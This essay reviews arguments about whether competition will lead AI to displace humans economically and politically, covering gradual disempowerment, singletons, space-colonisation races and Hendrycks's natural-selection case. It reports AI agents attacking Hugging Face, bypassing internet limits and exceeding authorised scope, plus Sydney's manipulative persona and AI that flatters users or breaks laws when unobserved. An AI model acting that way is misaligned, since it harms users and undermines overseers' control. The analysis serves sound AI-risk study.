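The higher wage is possible because of comparative advantage, a principle that David Ricardo set out in 1817 to explain trade between countries. A machine may be better than people at everything, but while it does one job it can't do another. Suppose it rents for $500 an hour because it can earn that much designing drugs. Using it for an hour to make 100 units instead would cost $500. Ten people can make the same 100 units in an hour, so it is worth paying them up to $50 each and leaving the machine to design drugs.

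Comparative advantage therefore protects wages as long as machine time is scarce. If manufacturers can keep building machines, competition pushes the rent down towards the cost of making and running them. People still have a comparative advantage in some kind of work, but it may pay only $0.50 an hour. Horses had the same problem after tractors and lorries became cheap. They could still pull things, but for most of them the work was worth less than their feed. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960.

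A wage of $0.50 an hour need not mean poverty, because an hour's work still buys ten units of the product. If everything people needed became equally cheap, they would be no worse off. The danger comes from things machines can't make more of, such as land. Someone who needs $20 a day for land and energy can't pay for them with the $4 earned in eight hours.

The reason machine time is scarce also matters. If chips are hard to make, the person in the example may earn $50 an hour while food and heating stay cheap. If electricity is scarce, people have to compete with machines for power, and $50 may not buy much.

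### Models of an economy that does not need workers

In 2018, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz considered what would happen if machines could replace workers and also make necessities more expensive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) summarises their argument. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to more complex work. AI could do nearly all mental work, which Korinek and Stiglitz call worker-replacing technological change. If AI also multiplied quickly, it could create the kind of competition Thomas Malthus described, in which a growing population competes for a limited supply of necessities. People might be unable to afford basic goods and too weak to defend their property rights.

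For this outcome to occur, machines would have to be able to do the work and multiply faster than the supply of necessities grows, and governments would have to fail to redistribute enough of the new wealth.

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale and a member of an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, is more optimistic about wages in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of work, including physical and social work, given enough computing power. He also assumes that computing power grows without limit, and that competitive markets pay workers and the owners of computers according to what each adds to output.

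Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and gives energy production as a possible example. He calls other work supplementary, and suggests this may include hospitality and literature. Only supplementary work could remain exclusively human, because comparative advantage would not reserve bottleneck work for people indefinitely. If only people repaired power lines and computers did everything else, output elsewhere would grow while the number of repairs stayed the same. Each extra repair would become more valuable until it was worth using computers for repairs too, though people might still do some of them.

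If all work is a bottleneck, total output in the long run is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, and A is what one unit of computing power produces. A worker earns A multiplied by the computing power that his work saves. This matches the machine example, where an hour of human work saved a tenth of an hour of machine time. People who do supplementary work that nobody automates earn even less than the computing power needed to replace them would cost, because otherwise firms would automate it.

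Workers' share of income is H ÷ (Q + H), which approaches zero as computing power grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that the economy's computers can perform about 10^21, which would match only 1,000 to 100,000 of the world's roughly 8 billion brains. If computing power doubled every year, it would match all of them in roughly 16 to 23 years. This comparison is a crude guide to H, because a program may need far less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

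Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI, even if workers' share of income shrinks. A representative group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce as much as they did before AI existed. In a competitive economy, moving them there could not raise total output, so they must add at least as much outside the zone as they would produce inside it, and they are paid what they add.

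Restrepo acknowledges that this argument fails if production also needs a limited resource such as land, because the zone would have to compete for it with the AI economy. He replies that AI would help expand the supply of such resources, and that combined income from wages and land would rise even if it didn't. But a rise in combined income doesn't help a tenant, whose rent goes up while someone else receives the extra income.

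The total also doesn't show sudden losses. If computing power is plentiful and the pace of automation depends on software, people who do the last task in their field that hasn't been automated can earn a large premium. They lose it as soon as someone automates that task.

In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Jan Kulveit objects that economists writing about such a world often change a few quantities and assume that society otherwise keeps its present structure. Restrepo's model is open to this objection because it assumes competitive markets throughout and does not cover who would enforce ownership if workers, voters and soldiers no longer mattered to the economy.

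The labour market still looks far from the end point of these models. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers' share of American income has stayed at about 60% for over a century. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) combined surveys of Danish workers with official records and found that AI chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours by the end of 2024. But Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford used American payroll records up to mid-2025 and found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% relative to less exposed work.

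These findings do not test predictions about machines that can do every job. Healthy wages now are also not strong evidence against a later fall. Kulveit and colleagues, inspired by simulations by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, illustrate a path in which wages rise, then collapse before automation is complete.

### Losing wages, ownership or control

People can lose their wages but keep their property, like a retired landlord who lives on rent. They can also lose control of property they still own, like an heir whose trustees make all the decisions. Human dominance depends mainly on control, so a fall in wages threatens it only if people also lose ownership or political power.

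Hanson's advice to own a broad range of assets protects only people who have assets before their wages fall. He suggested that governments could tax uploads and copying and give the proceeds to people without assets.

Even ownership may offer little protection when an economy changes quickly. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of English aristocrats, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

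*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* instead predicts that existing powers will become more entrenched. Its author expects that AI that replaces labour will make factories, data centres and money more important relative to people, and so give society less reason to care about people. The two views differ on whether today's owners would stay in charge, but both are discouraging for people who own very little.

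*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. No single authority holds this capacity, and people may give it up through many small delegations that each make sense at the time. By this definition, even a wealthy population has lost control if it can no longer change course.

### Why economies, cultures and states serve people

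Kulveit and his five co-authors argue that people could lose wages, ownership and control without any AI system trying to seize power. They call this gradual disempowerment. They begin by explaining why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do.

People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think the systems' dependence on human work and thought matters more. An economy without healthy workers produces little, and a government without willing officials can't collect taxes. Because this dependence has always existed, people may underestimate how much it protects them.

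Firms supply coffee to ordinary people because those people can pay for it, and they can pay mainly because they do useful work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP. If AI did that work, most people would lose their main source of income and with it their influence over what firms produce.

Firms would have strong reasons to replace workers with AI. They can copy AI systems, run them day and night, and avoid minimum wages and social security contributions. A firm that insisted on close human supervision could lose business to one that did not. People might also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would leave employers even more dependent on AI.

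At first people might grow richer while their share of economic influence shrank. Later, AI systems could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and firms might stop making some of the things people need. Kulveit and colleagues quote a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which an economy loses its human customers. Automated companies prefer to trade with one another because they close deals faster. Once these companies can supply one another with everything they need, they have no commercial reason to protect human well-being.

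The most destructive beliefs have tended to disappear along with the communities that held them. This limit on destructive beliefs weakens if AI systems can create and spread ideas without people. AI could also produce persuasive ideas faster than societies learn to resist them.

Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of a cultural pattern that machines reproduce easily. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes displayed a volatile and manipulative personality called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, journalists wrote about them, and the texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in some models from other companies. The harm was small, and Sydney spread largely because people found it fascinating, so the example does not yet show culture evolving independently of human selection.

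States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given rulers a reason to educate them and extend their rights. Governments funded mainly by oil can be less responsive, because they depend less on taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of powerful groups. The same might be true of a government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies. Norway is a counterexample, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. AI could also replace soldiers and police officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd, and help a government stop protests before they begin.

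If the economy stopped serving citizens, a state that still served them could try to correct it, for instance by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make people depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Regulating AI-generated culture would give governments more power over what citizens think. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

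This is the kind of selection that Alchian described among firms and Dafoe among societies. Organisations that replace people with machines grow at the expense of those that do not, regardless of anyone's intentions. The argument does not depend on AI systems themselves evolving or wanting anything.

### Whether everyone would lose, or only most people

Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that this process would probably concentrate power in a few people instead of taking it from everyone. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Owners have no competitive reason to hand over their property, because they can let an AI invest it without supervision and still keep the profits. If AI systems did earn wages, easy copying could push their pay down to subsistence, as in Hanson's model, or governments could tax it.

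Davidson also doubts that the leaders of a few powerful states and companies would let competition destroy their own power. They would be few enough to negotiate, and could ask truthful AI systems where events were heading. He thinks a few people gaining extreme power, or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe, is about ten times as likely as all humans losing power to AI that does what its developers intend. These are guesses, but the distinction matters because if a few people gained extreme power, humans would remain dominant but most people would not share in that dominance.

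Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument answer that ownership is less secure than Davidson assumes. Property rights depend on a state to enforce them. Someone who loses his savings today can go back to work, but could not if machines did all the work. People can also keep formal power without real control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends the money.

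The comparison with kings fits both a gradual loss of human power and the more familiar fear that AI would take power by force. Parliament's supporters fought a civil war against Charles I and beheaded him. Later kings gave up much of their power more peacefully, partly because they knew what could happen if they refused.

Davidson expects people's spending to keep culture within limits, because customers decide what sells and few people will imitate those visibly harmed by AI-made culture. But culture also shapes what customers want. Winner made the same point about organisations that create demand for their own products. If AI systems produced most of what people read and watched, demand would be a weaker check on them. Davidson answers that people would still own the AI systems, but that again leaves most of the influence with a small group.

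Davidson finds one version of gradual disempowerment more plausible. In it, many companies compete to sell AI that flatters its users and plays down unwelcome facts. People who give this AI more control get ahead of their neighbours and come to believe they are right to do so. Those who object use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of resources shrinks. A growing part of the economy serves goals people would not have chosen, even though no AI system seeks power.

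*Who's in Charge* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, connects this kind of process to individual behaviour. If teams of people and AI are more productive than people working alone, and their work expresses different values, it will displace purely human work and move the economy and culture away from human values. Researchers could look for such a change by comparing the two groups' work, long before anyone lost political power.

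Davidson also argues that not every transfer of decisions to AI is a loss. On this view, humans are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-designed AI might serve them better than they would serve themselves. That may be true of many decisions, but under the definition in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, people keep control only if they can change the AI's goals when they come to regret them.

### Whether people would resist in time

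Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) that Kulveit and colleagues leave out conflict and describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In their account, feedback between economy, culture and state only makes matters worse. Jedlička expects people to organise against AI as well as for it, and countries to adopt it at different speeds, so the process could slow down, split or reverse.

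Jedlička also points out that people respond to what they believe is coming. If customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and may cause it to fail. Fear of advanced AI could likewise cause an upheaval before AI can replace most workers. He calls such a break in social life a social singularity, as distinct from a sudden leap in the technology.

This is a good objection to any claim that the outcome is fixed, but Kulveit and colleagues do not claim that, since they think people can still intervene. Social conflict also does not necessarily protect human control. A frightened government might automate its police sooner, and a country that expected war might hand more military decisions to AI.

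Kulveit and colleagues propose that governments track how much influence people still have, require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, and tax the revenue those systems generate. They also suggest developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. Many of these measures would sacrifice some of the value AI could produce, so companies would have a reason to evade them, and countries that adopted them alone could fall behind. The researchers therefore expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, and they admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

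Davidson suggests leaving much of this work until later, because a gradual problem will be easier to understand once it appears and AI may help to solve it. But people may have less bargaining power by then. In 1960, dockworkers on the American west coast agreed to let employers introduce labour-saving machinery in return for payments into a fund that guaranteed their pay and let older men retire early. They got these terms because employers still needed them to unload ships and a strike would have been expensive. If machines could already have unloaded the ships without them, the employers would have had little reason to pay.

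## From 2004: whether coordination can stop selection against what people value

The dockworkers' employers could afford to pay for the right to use machinery because the agreement covered the ports of a whole coast, so no port could undercut another by refusing to pay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks people may need a similar worldwide arrangement. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argued that competition could eventually eliminate consciousness and enjoyment. If competition tends that way, he thought, only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could prevent this outcome.

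### Why past progress is weak evidence

Bostrom began by arguing against the view that evolution and technology will probably continue in a good direction because evolution has produced minds and technology has produced longer and richer lives. He called this view Panglossian, after the philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide* who thinks everything is for the best.

The record may owe a lot to luck. Suppose life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began. Observers would exist only on the remaining planets, and all of them would look back on an unbroken record of success. So the human record does not show that success is common. And even if the rise of intelligence was almost inevitable, whatever caused it may not go on producing things that people value.

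The prosperity of the past two centuries may also be temporary. Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. It has outpaced population growth partly because people have fewer children than they could support and children take many years to grow up. Neither limit applies to uploads. If the number of uploads started at one and doubled every day, there would be more than 8 billion after 33 days. Bostrom points out that even colonists who spread through space at the speed of light could not add resources as fast as unchecked copying adds people. A government that guaranteed every upload an income without limiting copies would soon go bankrupt.

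### Minds without consciousness, and work without enjoyment

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, uploads learn to separate the parts of their minds and trade them. An upload that has to do its accounts rents an arithmetic module, and later hires modules to handle language and to make decisions about its own life. Some uploads go on doing everything themselves, but they are less efficient, and the others gradually outcompete them. Eventually the economy may consist of modules and vast combinations of modules, none of them conscious. Such a society could be rich and technologically advanced, but it would contain no one who could benefit.

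Bostrom does not object to machines replacing biological humans, because he thinks a conscious mind on a silicon chip could matter just as much as a human one. A world of happy uploaded minds could therefore satisfy him even if biological humans had lost their dominance.

In his other scenario, workers remain conscious but lose most of what makes life worth living. People enjoy jokes, friendship and sport because these tastes helped their ancestors leave descendants. In a future economy, the fittest worker may be one that does repetitive work without pause and wants nothing else.

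Play and art might survive as ways of showing off. A peacock's tail is a reliable sign of health because a sick peacock could not grow one. Bostrom doubts that much would survive this way. Many such displays exist to attract mates, and uploads would copy themselves without mating. An auditor could also inspect an upload directly, so the upload would not need to show off its abilities. Some displays are also worthless in themselves, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying their wealth in potlatch ceremonies.

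Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, compares this process to Spiegelman's RNA experiments, in which the strands shrank from 4,500 bases to 220 in 74 generations and lost nearly everything they did not need for copying. The experiments show how quickly selection can strip a replicator of abilities that no longer help it replicate. But the RNA could shrink so far only because the experimenters supplied everything else it needed. An economy has no outside supplier, so its members have to keep whatever abilities production requires.

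Consciousness may be one of those abilities. Bostrom's scenarios follow only if engineers can copy and modify minds, if unconscious or joyless workers are more productive than the alternatives, and if nothing stops such workers from multiplying. The productivity assumption is the most doubtful, because nobody knows what consciousness contributes to thinking. Bostrom also grants that mental modules may work well together only in roughly human combinations. He claims only that people have no good reason to be confident of avoiding either outcome.

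### Why Bostrom thinks a local policy would fail

Bostrom calls agents eudaemonic, from a Greek word for flourishing, if they remain conscious and do things worth doing for their own sake. People could try to protect such agents by preventing any other kind from arising. Error-correcting codes could eliminate almost all accidental copying mistakes, but minds also change through learning, enhancement and new combinations of modules. To prevent all of this, a government might have to stop society from changing. Some people alive today would also gladly copy themselves many times and give up leisure to get ahead, and Bostrom sees no way to remove them that is both practical and ethical.

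He therefore prefers to change which agents succeed. Laws and institutions already influence this. A government could tax outsourced mental work and subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that firms would outsource only where they gained most. It would not need to eliminate unconscious agents, which could be useful as long as they did not take over the resources that eudaemonic agents live on.

Markets alone would probably not provide this protection. Powerful competitors might seize eudaemonic agents' property or persuade governments to change the law in their favour. The agents' own descendants might come to want different things. Free-riding is also a problem, because a million people may all want eudaemonic life to continue into the distant future, but each can see that one contribution makes almost no difference, so nobody contributes. Even if property rights held, unconscious competitors could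 claim anything still unowned, including most of space.

If a single country taxed outsourcing and its rivals did not, the rivals would grow faster, and selection would resume among countries, as in Dafoe's theory. The country's leaders might foresee this and drop the tax long before anyone overtook them. A singleton has no rivals to overtake it, so it can remain less productive than it could be.

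For Bostrom, a singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, an extremely powerful AI, a stable alliance or even a moral code that people everywhere enforce. A singleton could leave most of life alone and allow experiments, as long as it could intervene if one became dangerous. It could also emerge from a war if agents learned to bind themselves permanently to an alliance. Some eudaemonic agents might then end up on the winning side with their safety guaranteed, but Bostrom considers this route risky and resource-intensive.

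His case against local policies depends on how strong the competition is. Suppose two regions start with equal wealth, and one grows by 3% a year while the other grows by 2.9% because it protects what its people value. After a thousand years, the slower region would still hold 27% of their combined wealth. Rich countries today spend a large part of their income on pensions and parks, and their neighbours have not overrun them. But if the two regions grew at these rates every day instead of every year, the slower one's share would fall to 27% in less than three years.

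### Selection among space colonists

Robin Hanson had already worked out how a race without a singleton might go. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, imagined colonists who spread from star to star when nobody can enforce ownership of the stars ahead. A colony builds up resources and then launches small craft, which he calls seeds, towards new stars. At the very front, where nearly all the stars ahead are free, the average number of new colonies that each colony founds is

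G = (resources − cost of the launcher) ÷ (cost per seed × seeds launched for each one that survives)

Suppose a colony waits until it has 1,100 units of resources, then spends 100 on a launcher and the rest on seeds at one unit each. If one seed in 500 survives, its 1,000 seeds will start two colonies. A colony that launched earlier, with 600 units, would start only one, but its descendants would reach the next stars sooner. Selection therefore pushes G down to 1 at the front, because whenever it is higher, some colonists can sacrifice growth for speed and overtake the rest. On average, only one seed from each colony at the front then succeeds, even if the colony launches an enormous number.

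Hanson argues that colonists who stop to build a lasting civilisation fall behind. He compares the race to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the tree trunks. His result assumes that colonists differ in their strategies, pass them on, and act independently for many generations. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) estimated at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of humanity's descendants in a million years.

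Hanson also thinks people would have only a limited time to prevent the race. While economic growth and invention around Earth are still rapid, a later, richer expedition can catch anyone who leaves without permission. Once growth slows and everyone has much the same technology, no one can catch colonists with a long head start. A singleton would therefore have to exist before rival colonists got away. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could postpone colonisation until it knew how to build colonists that would reliably obey its basic laws.

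Astronomy is little help in testing any of this. Hanson argues that a wave of alien colonists could have passed through our region and left the solar system untouched, but the sky would look just as empty if there had never been any colonists.

### Winning first and pursuing values later

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman argued that colonists who want to create happy lives could expand almost exactly as fast as colonists who care only about expansion. They would use the fastest strategy until they reached the last accessible galaxies, then use their resources to create happy lives. A probe has to carry a huge amount of information about navigation and engineering anyway, so instructions about what to do after the race would add very little. If those instructions slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would be less than four light-days behind after a journey of ten billion light-years.

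Even that handicap would eventually decide an endless race, but this race has to end because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. Economic races also have limits. The region that grew by 2.9% a year instead of 3% would hold less than 1% of the combined wealth after 5,000 years, but by then its rival would have to be about 10^64 times as rich as when it started.

Paul Christiano's *Why might the future be good?* (2013) applies similar reasoning to competition in general. Anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to survive, acquire resources and defend them, whether they want to fill the universe with happy people or with copies of themselves. Selection among agents that plan well therefore does little to change their ultimate aims. Selection does favour patience, because patient investors accumulate more wealth. People who care about the next century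 also work to influence it, while others pursue benefits for themselves now. Christiano expects selfish, short-term preferences to lose influence and thinks the future will probably be more altruistic than the present.

Christiano offers two reasons why evolution has not worked this way so far. Animals rarely plan backwards from a distant goal, so selection has favoured drives such as hunger that lead them to reproduce without a plan. Humans plan better, but they cannot copy their values exactly. Children form their own opinions, and new staff gradually change a charity's aims. Machines that could plan well and copy their goals would not have these limitations.

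Shulman and Christiano assume that agents can copy a winning strategy and keep their own values. This is plausible when the strategy is a probe design, but much less so in Bostrom's scenarios, where agents win by giving up consciousness or by wanting nothing except work. An agent that did this could not simply change back once the competition ended. It would have to leave instructions for unconscious machines to create conscious beings again.

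Those instructions would have to last. If 1% of colonies lost the original values in each generation and none recovered them, 37% would still have them after 100 generations, compared with 99.99% if only one in a million lost them each generation. Shulman thinks error-correcting codes could make serious copying errors extremely rare. But these codes preserve only the text of the instructions, and a machine that learns may start interpreting the same text differently. Bostrom thought nobody could reliably prevent that kind of change.

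Waiting would also require people to give up comforts for descendants they will never meet, which Hanson told Shulman would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that self-control is easier to program into a probe than to find in a person. The colonists must also recognise when the race is over and be able to defend what they hold once they stop racing.

Hanson supports Shulman on defence. He expects interstellar travel to take so many resources that even a moderately developed colony could repel invaders. A few colonists left behind by those at the front could therefore settle the surrounding region and keep it. Competition at the front selects only weakly against leaving them behind, so their values could differ from the values that competition favours there.

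*Should we expect the future to be good* criticises Christiano's conclusion on different grounds. People with good values may not gain disproportionate influence, and if they do, they may still fail to make the future go well, because the outcome depends on a vast number of interacting factors, many of them unknown.

Even if Shulman and Christiano are right, they show only how human values could survive, not how humans could stay dominant. Biological humans cannot copy themselves in a day or travel for billions of years between galaxies. Machines would have to compete on their behalf, and humans would depend on those machines to carry out their wishes once the competition was over.

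### Futures that nobody chose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. He avoids the question of whether that direction is bad, so such a future could turn out well. Competition that people set up on purpose, as in elections, does not make a future evolutionary.

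His historical example is farming. Farmers could get more food from an area of land than hunter-gatherers, so they became more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming, even though early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease. Most people would probably not have chosen this, but Stone Age people had no way to decide together across whole continents.

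Assadi thinks that recent experience may lead people to underestimate competition. Many people live far above subsistence, so they can survive choices that put them at a disadvantage. Technology also changes so quickly that no set of institutions has time to displace all the others before conditions change. If growth and invention eventually slow down, selection will have more time to act.

A world government could prevent an evolutionary future by banning advantageous practices that people do not want. Political units have grown from small bands to superpowers, but no state has ruled the world. One country might conquer the rest if its economy accelerated first. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to 95%. Yet even a world government that lasted a million years would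 cover only a tiny part of the time the Earth can still support life.

States might also cooperate without a common ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each fisher then moved to the next spot every day, and the fishers enforced the system themselves.

Cooperation is harder for states, because each may hide its strength or break its promises once it has become stronger. States could put down large deposits that they forfeit if they break a treaty. They might also build machines together to enforce it, but one side could secretly rig them. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to rig software for verifying nuclear disarmament. The winning program looked legitimate, but it could accept an object containing very little fissile material as a real warhead. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to prove their intentions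 by showing one another their code. Assadi replies that if such systems resemble today's, they may understand their own code little better than people understand their own brains.

If defence were much easier than attack, people could ignore their competitors without needing to cooperate. Hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because for a long time farmers had no ships that could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will isolate groups of galaxies from one another even more completely.

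If an evolutionary future is inevitable without at least one of these protections, its probability has a minimum:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Someone who puts each of the three probabilities on the right at 50% has to accept a chance of at least 12.5%. If all three are equal, the minimum falls below 1% only when each is about 21% or less. Assadi adds that these figures assume humanity survives, so anyone who expects extinction has to reduce them.

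The calculation also assumes that competition is always strong enough to decide the outcome when all three protections are absent. Markets give some reason to doubt this, since inefficient firms often survive for a long time. Assadi himself notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although he thinks this puts those countries at a disadvantage.

### The danger of fixing bad values

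A power strong enough to stop selection could also make a bad choice permanent. Bostrom acknowledged that a singleton might increase the risk of a permanent global oppressive regime. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a totalitarian world state would have no freer countries to be compared with and could stagnate without falling behind. Its rulers would have a reason to prefer stagnation, because forbidding all change is easier than working out which changes threaten them.

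Dictators die, and their successors often want something different. Assadi points out that AI systems need not age, that their owners could copy them exactly, and that someone could restore an earlier version if a system's goals drifted. Shulman relies on the same accurate copying to carry good values across the universe, but it would carry bad values equally well.

The danger is greater if people do not yet know what a good future would look like. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* starts from the idea that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of what is possible. People might still reach one. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers were trying to build them, and natural selection produced flight in animals more than once. Both took many attempts, however, and a world that fixed its values early would get only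 one. A world government that had permanently adopted the prevailing values of 1750 would probably still allow slavery.

Bostrom answers that a singleton could protect a few basic rules and leave everything else open. This would help, but somebody would have to decide what threatened the rules, and rulers tend to count their opponents as threats. Assadi reports that Hanson has the opposite worry, that a world government without competitors might decay with age, as organisms, firms and legal systems seem to. It would then be less permanent than its critics fear, but selection could resume when it collapsed.

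Assadi suggests that cooperation among many states may be a better aim than world government. He is also unsure how much deliberate effort could achieve. If competition has more influence on history than leaders do, leaders who try to stop it are likely to fail.

### Restraint among AI companies in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI showed that an AI company can pause training despite competition, at least for a few weeks. In July a large group of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September another agent got around limits on its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the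 company then said it would pause training and other work that lets its most capable models use tools.

OpenAI also gave up its planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Some people inside the industry wanted more. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. Later that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that the industry should control its pace. But Anthropic committed to only one step by itself, admitting the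 evaluators, which Altman promised to match. A company can do that without falling far behind its rivals, but it could lose a lot by slowing down alone.

Competition had already led Anthropic to drop a safety pledge in February. The company used to say that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that it would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This policy lets the company continue in a close race, when the pressure to neglect safety is likely to be strongest.

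The American government has not supplied the missing enforcement. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) quoted Trump as calling it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It has nothing like the deposits Assadi describes, which a company would lose by breaking its word. A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on advanced AI and to set up a channel for handling incidents. These may make later limits easier to negotiate, but they don't require either government to slow down.

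OpenAI's pauses count against the claim that competition leaves companies no choice, but they are weaker evidence about selection over decades. OpenAI acted after its own systems had caused trouble, and a company that holds back an unreliable product may be protecting its reputation and its customers. OpenAI also began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, soon after its first pause. Stronger evidence would be a company letting a rival stay ahead for years to avoid a danger that would fall mainly on other people.

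## From 2023: whether AI systems undergo natural selection

If AI companies can't hold back for long while their rivals press ahead, competition will help decide which AI systems spread. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this competition will favour systems that act against human interests, even if most developers want the opposite. Butler had expected machines to spread by serving people, whereas Hendrycks expects the most successful AI systems to deceive and manipulate them.

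### From variation to selfishness

Hendrycks first argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They will vary because a bank, an army and a person who wants a private assistant will each adapt a general model to their own needs. New systems will resemble older ones because developers modify earlier versions, and even those who train a system from scratch reuse designs and data that worked before. Some systems will also spread further than others, for example because they are cheaper or more accurate. Machines don't have to reproduce for this to happen, because developers can adopt a rival's successful design. After Google's Chrome displaced Internet Explorer, for example, Microsoft built a later browser on the technology underlying Chrome.

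In this account, most of the selection comes from competition between firms and between armed forces. A company begins by checking everything its AI produces. After months without a serious mistake, it drops the checks to save money. Later it replaces detailed instructions with broad goals, and gives the system a bank account and the power to hire and fire. More cautious companies lose business to it.

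The next premise is that selection favours selfish behaviour, by which Hendrycks means behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others. Such behaviour doesn't require selfish intent. A male lion often kills the cubs of other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner, so genes for killing cubs spread even though no lion understands why. Hendrycks imagines one AI agent whose owner tells it never to break the law and another whose owner tells it not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when that gives it an advantage.

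An AI system may also spread because it only appears useful. People reward answers they believe are true, so a system that repeats its users' mistakes may please them more than one that corrects those mistakes. A company that depends on a system every day will also hesitate to switch it off, which gives that system an advantage over one that is easy to replace.

Animals also help one another, and Hendrycks considers whether AI systems might help humans for similar reasons. Animals return favours, but he expects highly capable AI to gain little from human help. Animals protect relatives, who carry many of the same genes, but AI systems will have much more in common with each other than with people. Cooperative groups can beat uncooperative ones, but a group of AI systems would gain from including humans only if the humans contributed something. More intelligent systems might also discover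 moral truths, but this would protect people only if such truths exist, they favour humans, and the systems act on them.

Finally, Hendrycks expects AI to surpass humans at nearly every task and to evolve much faster. Computer hardware works at least a million times faster than neurons, so a machine that thought at that speed would do eleven days' worth of human thinking every second. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will tend to be selfish and will displace humans from control. He does not consider this certain, because worldwide coordination could reduce the competition and developers could learn to inspect and constrain what happens inside AI systems.

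### The premise that carries the conclusion

The conditions for selection do little to support this conclusion, because harmless things also meet them. Hendrycks lists musical genres, car designs and legal systems, and says that many such things pose no threat because they aren't agents or can't exist without people. But dogs are agents that vary, inherit traits and differ greatly in how many puppies they have, and breeders have made many of them gentle. The conclusion therefore rests on the premise that selection will favour selfish AI, which is true only if competition rewards selfishness more than customers, courts and developers punish it.

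The example of the law-breaking agent depends on this balance. Suppose breaking the law adds 2% a year to a company's value, but each year the authorities have a 5% chance of catching the company and imposing penalties worth half its value. The expected loss is 2.5% a year, so law-abiding rivals do better on average. If the chance of getting caught falls to 1%, the expected loss falls to 0.5%, and the law-breakers do better.

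Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself, and large language models acquired abilities that their developers had not expected. Developers did give up transparency for performance, but a system that is hard to understand does not necessarily protect itself.

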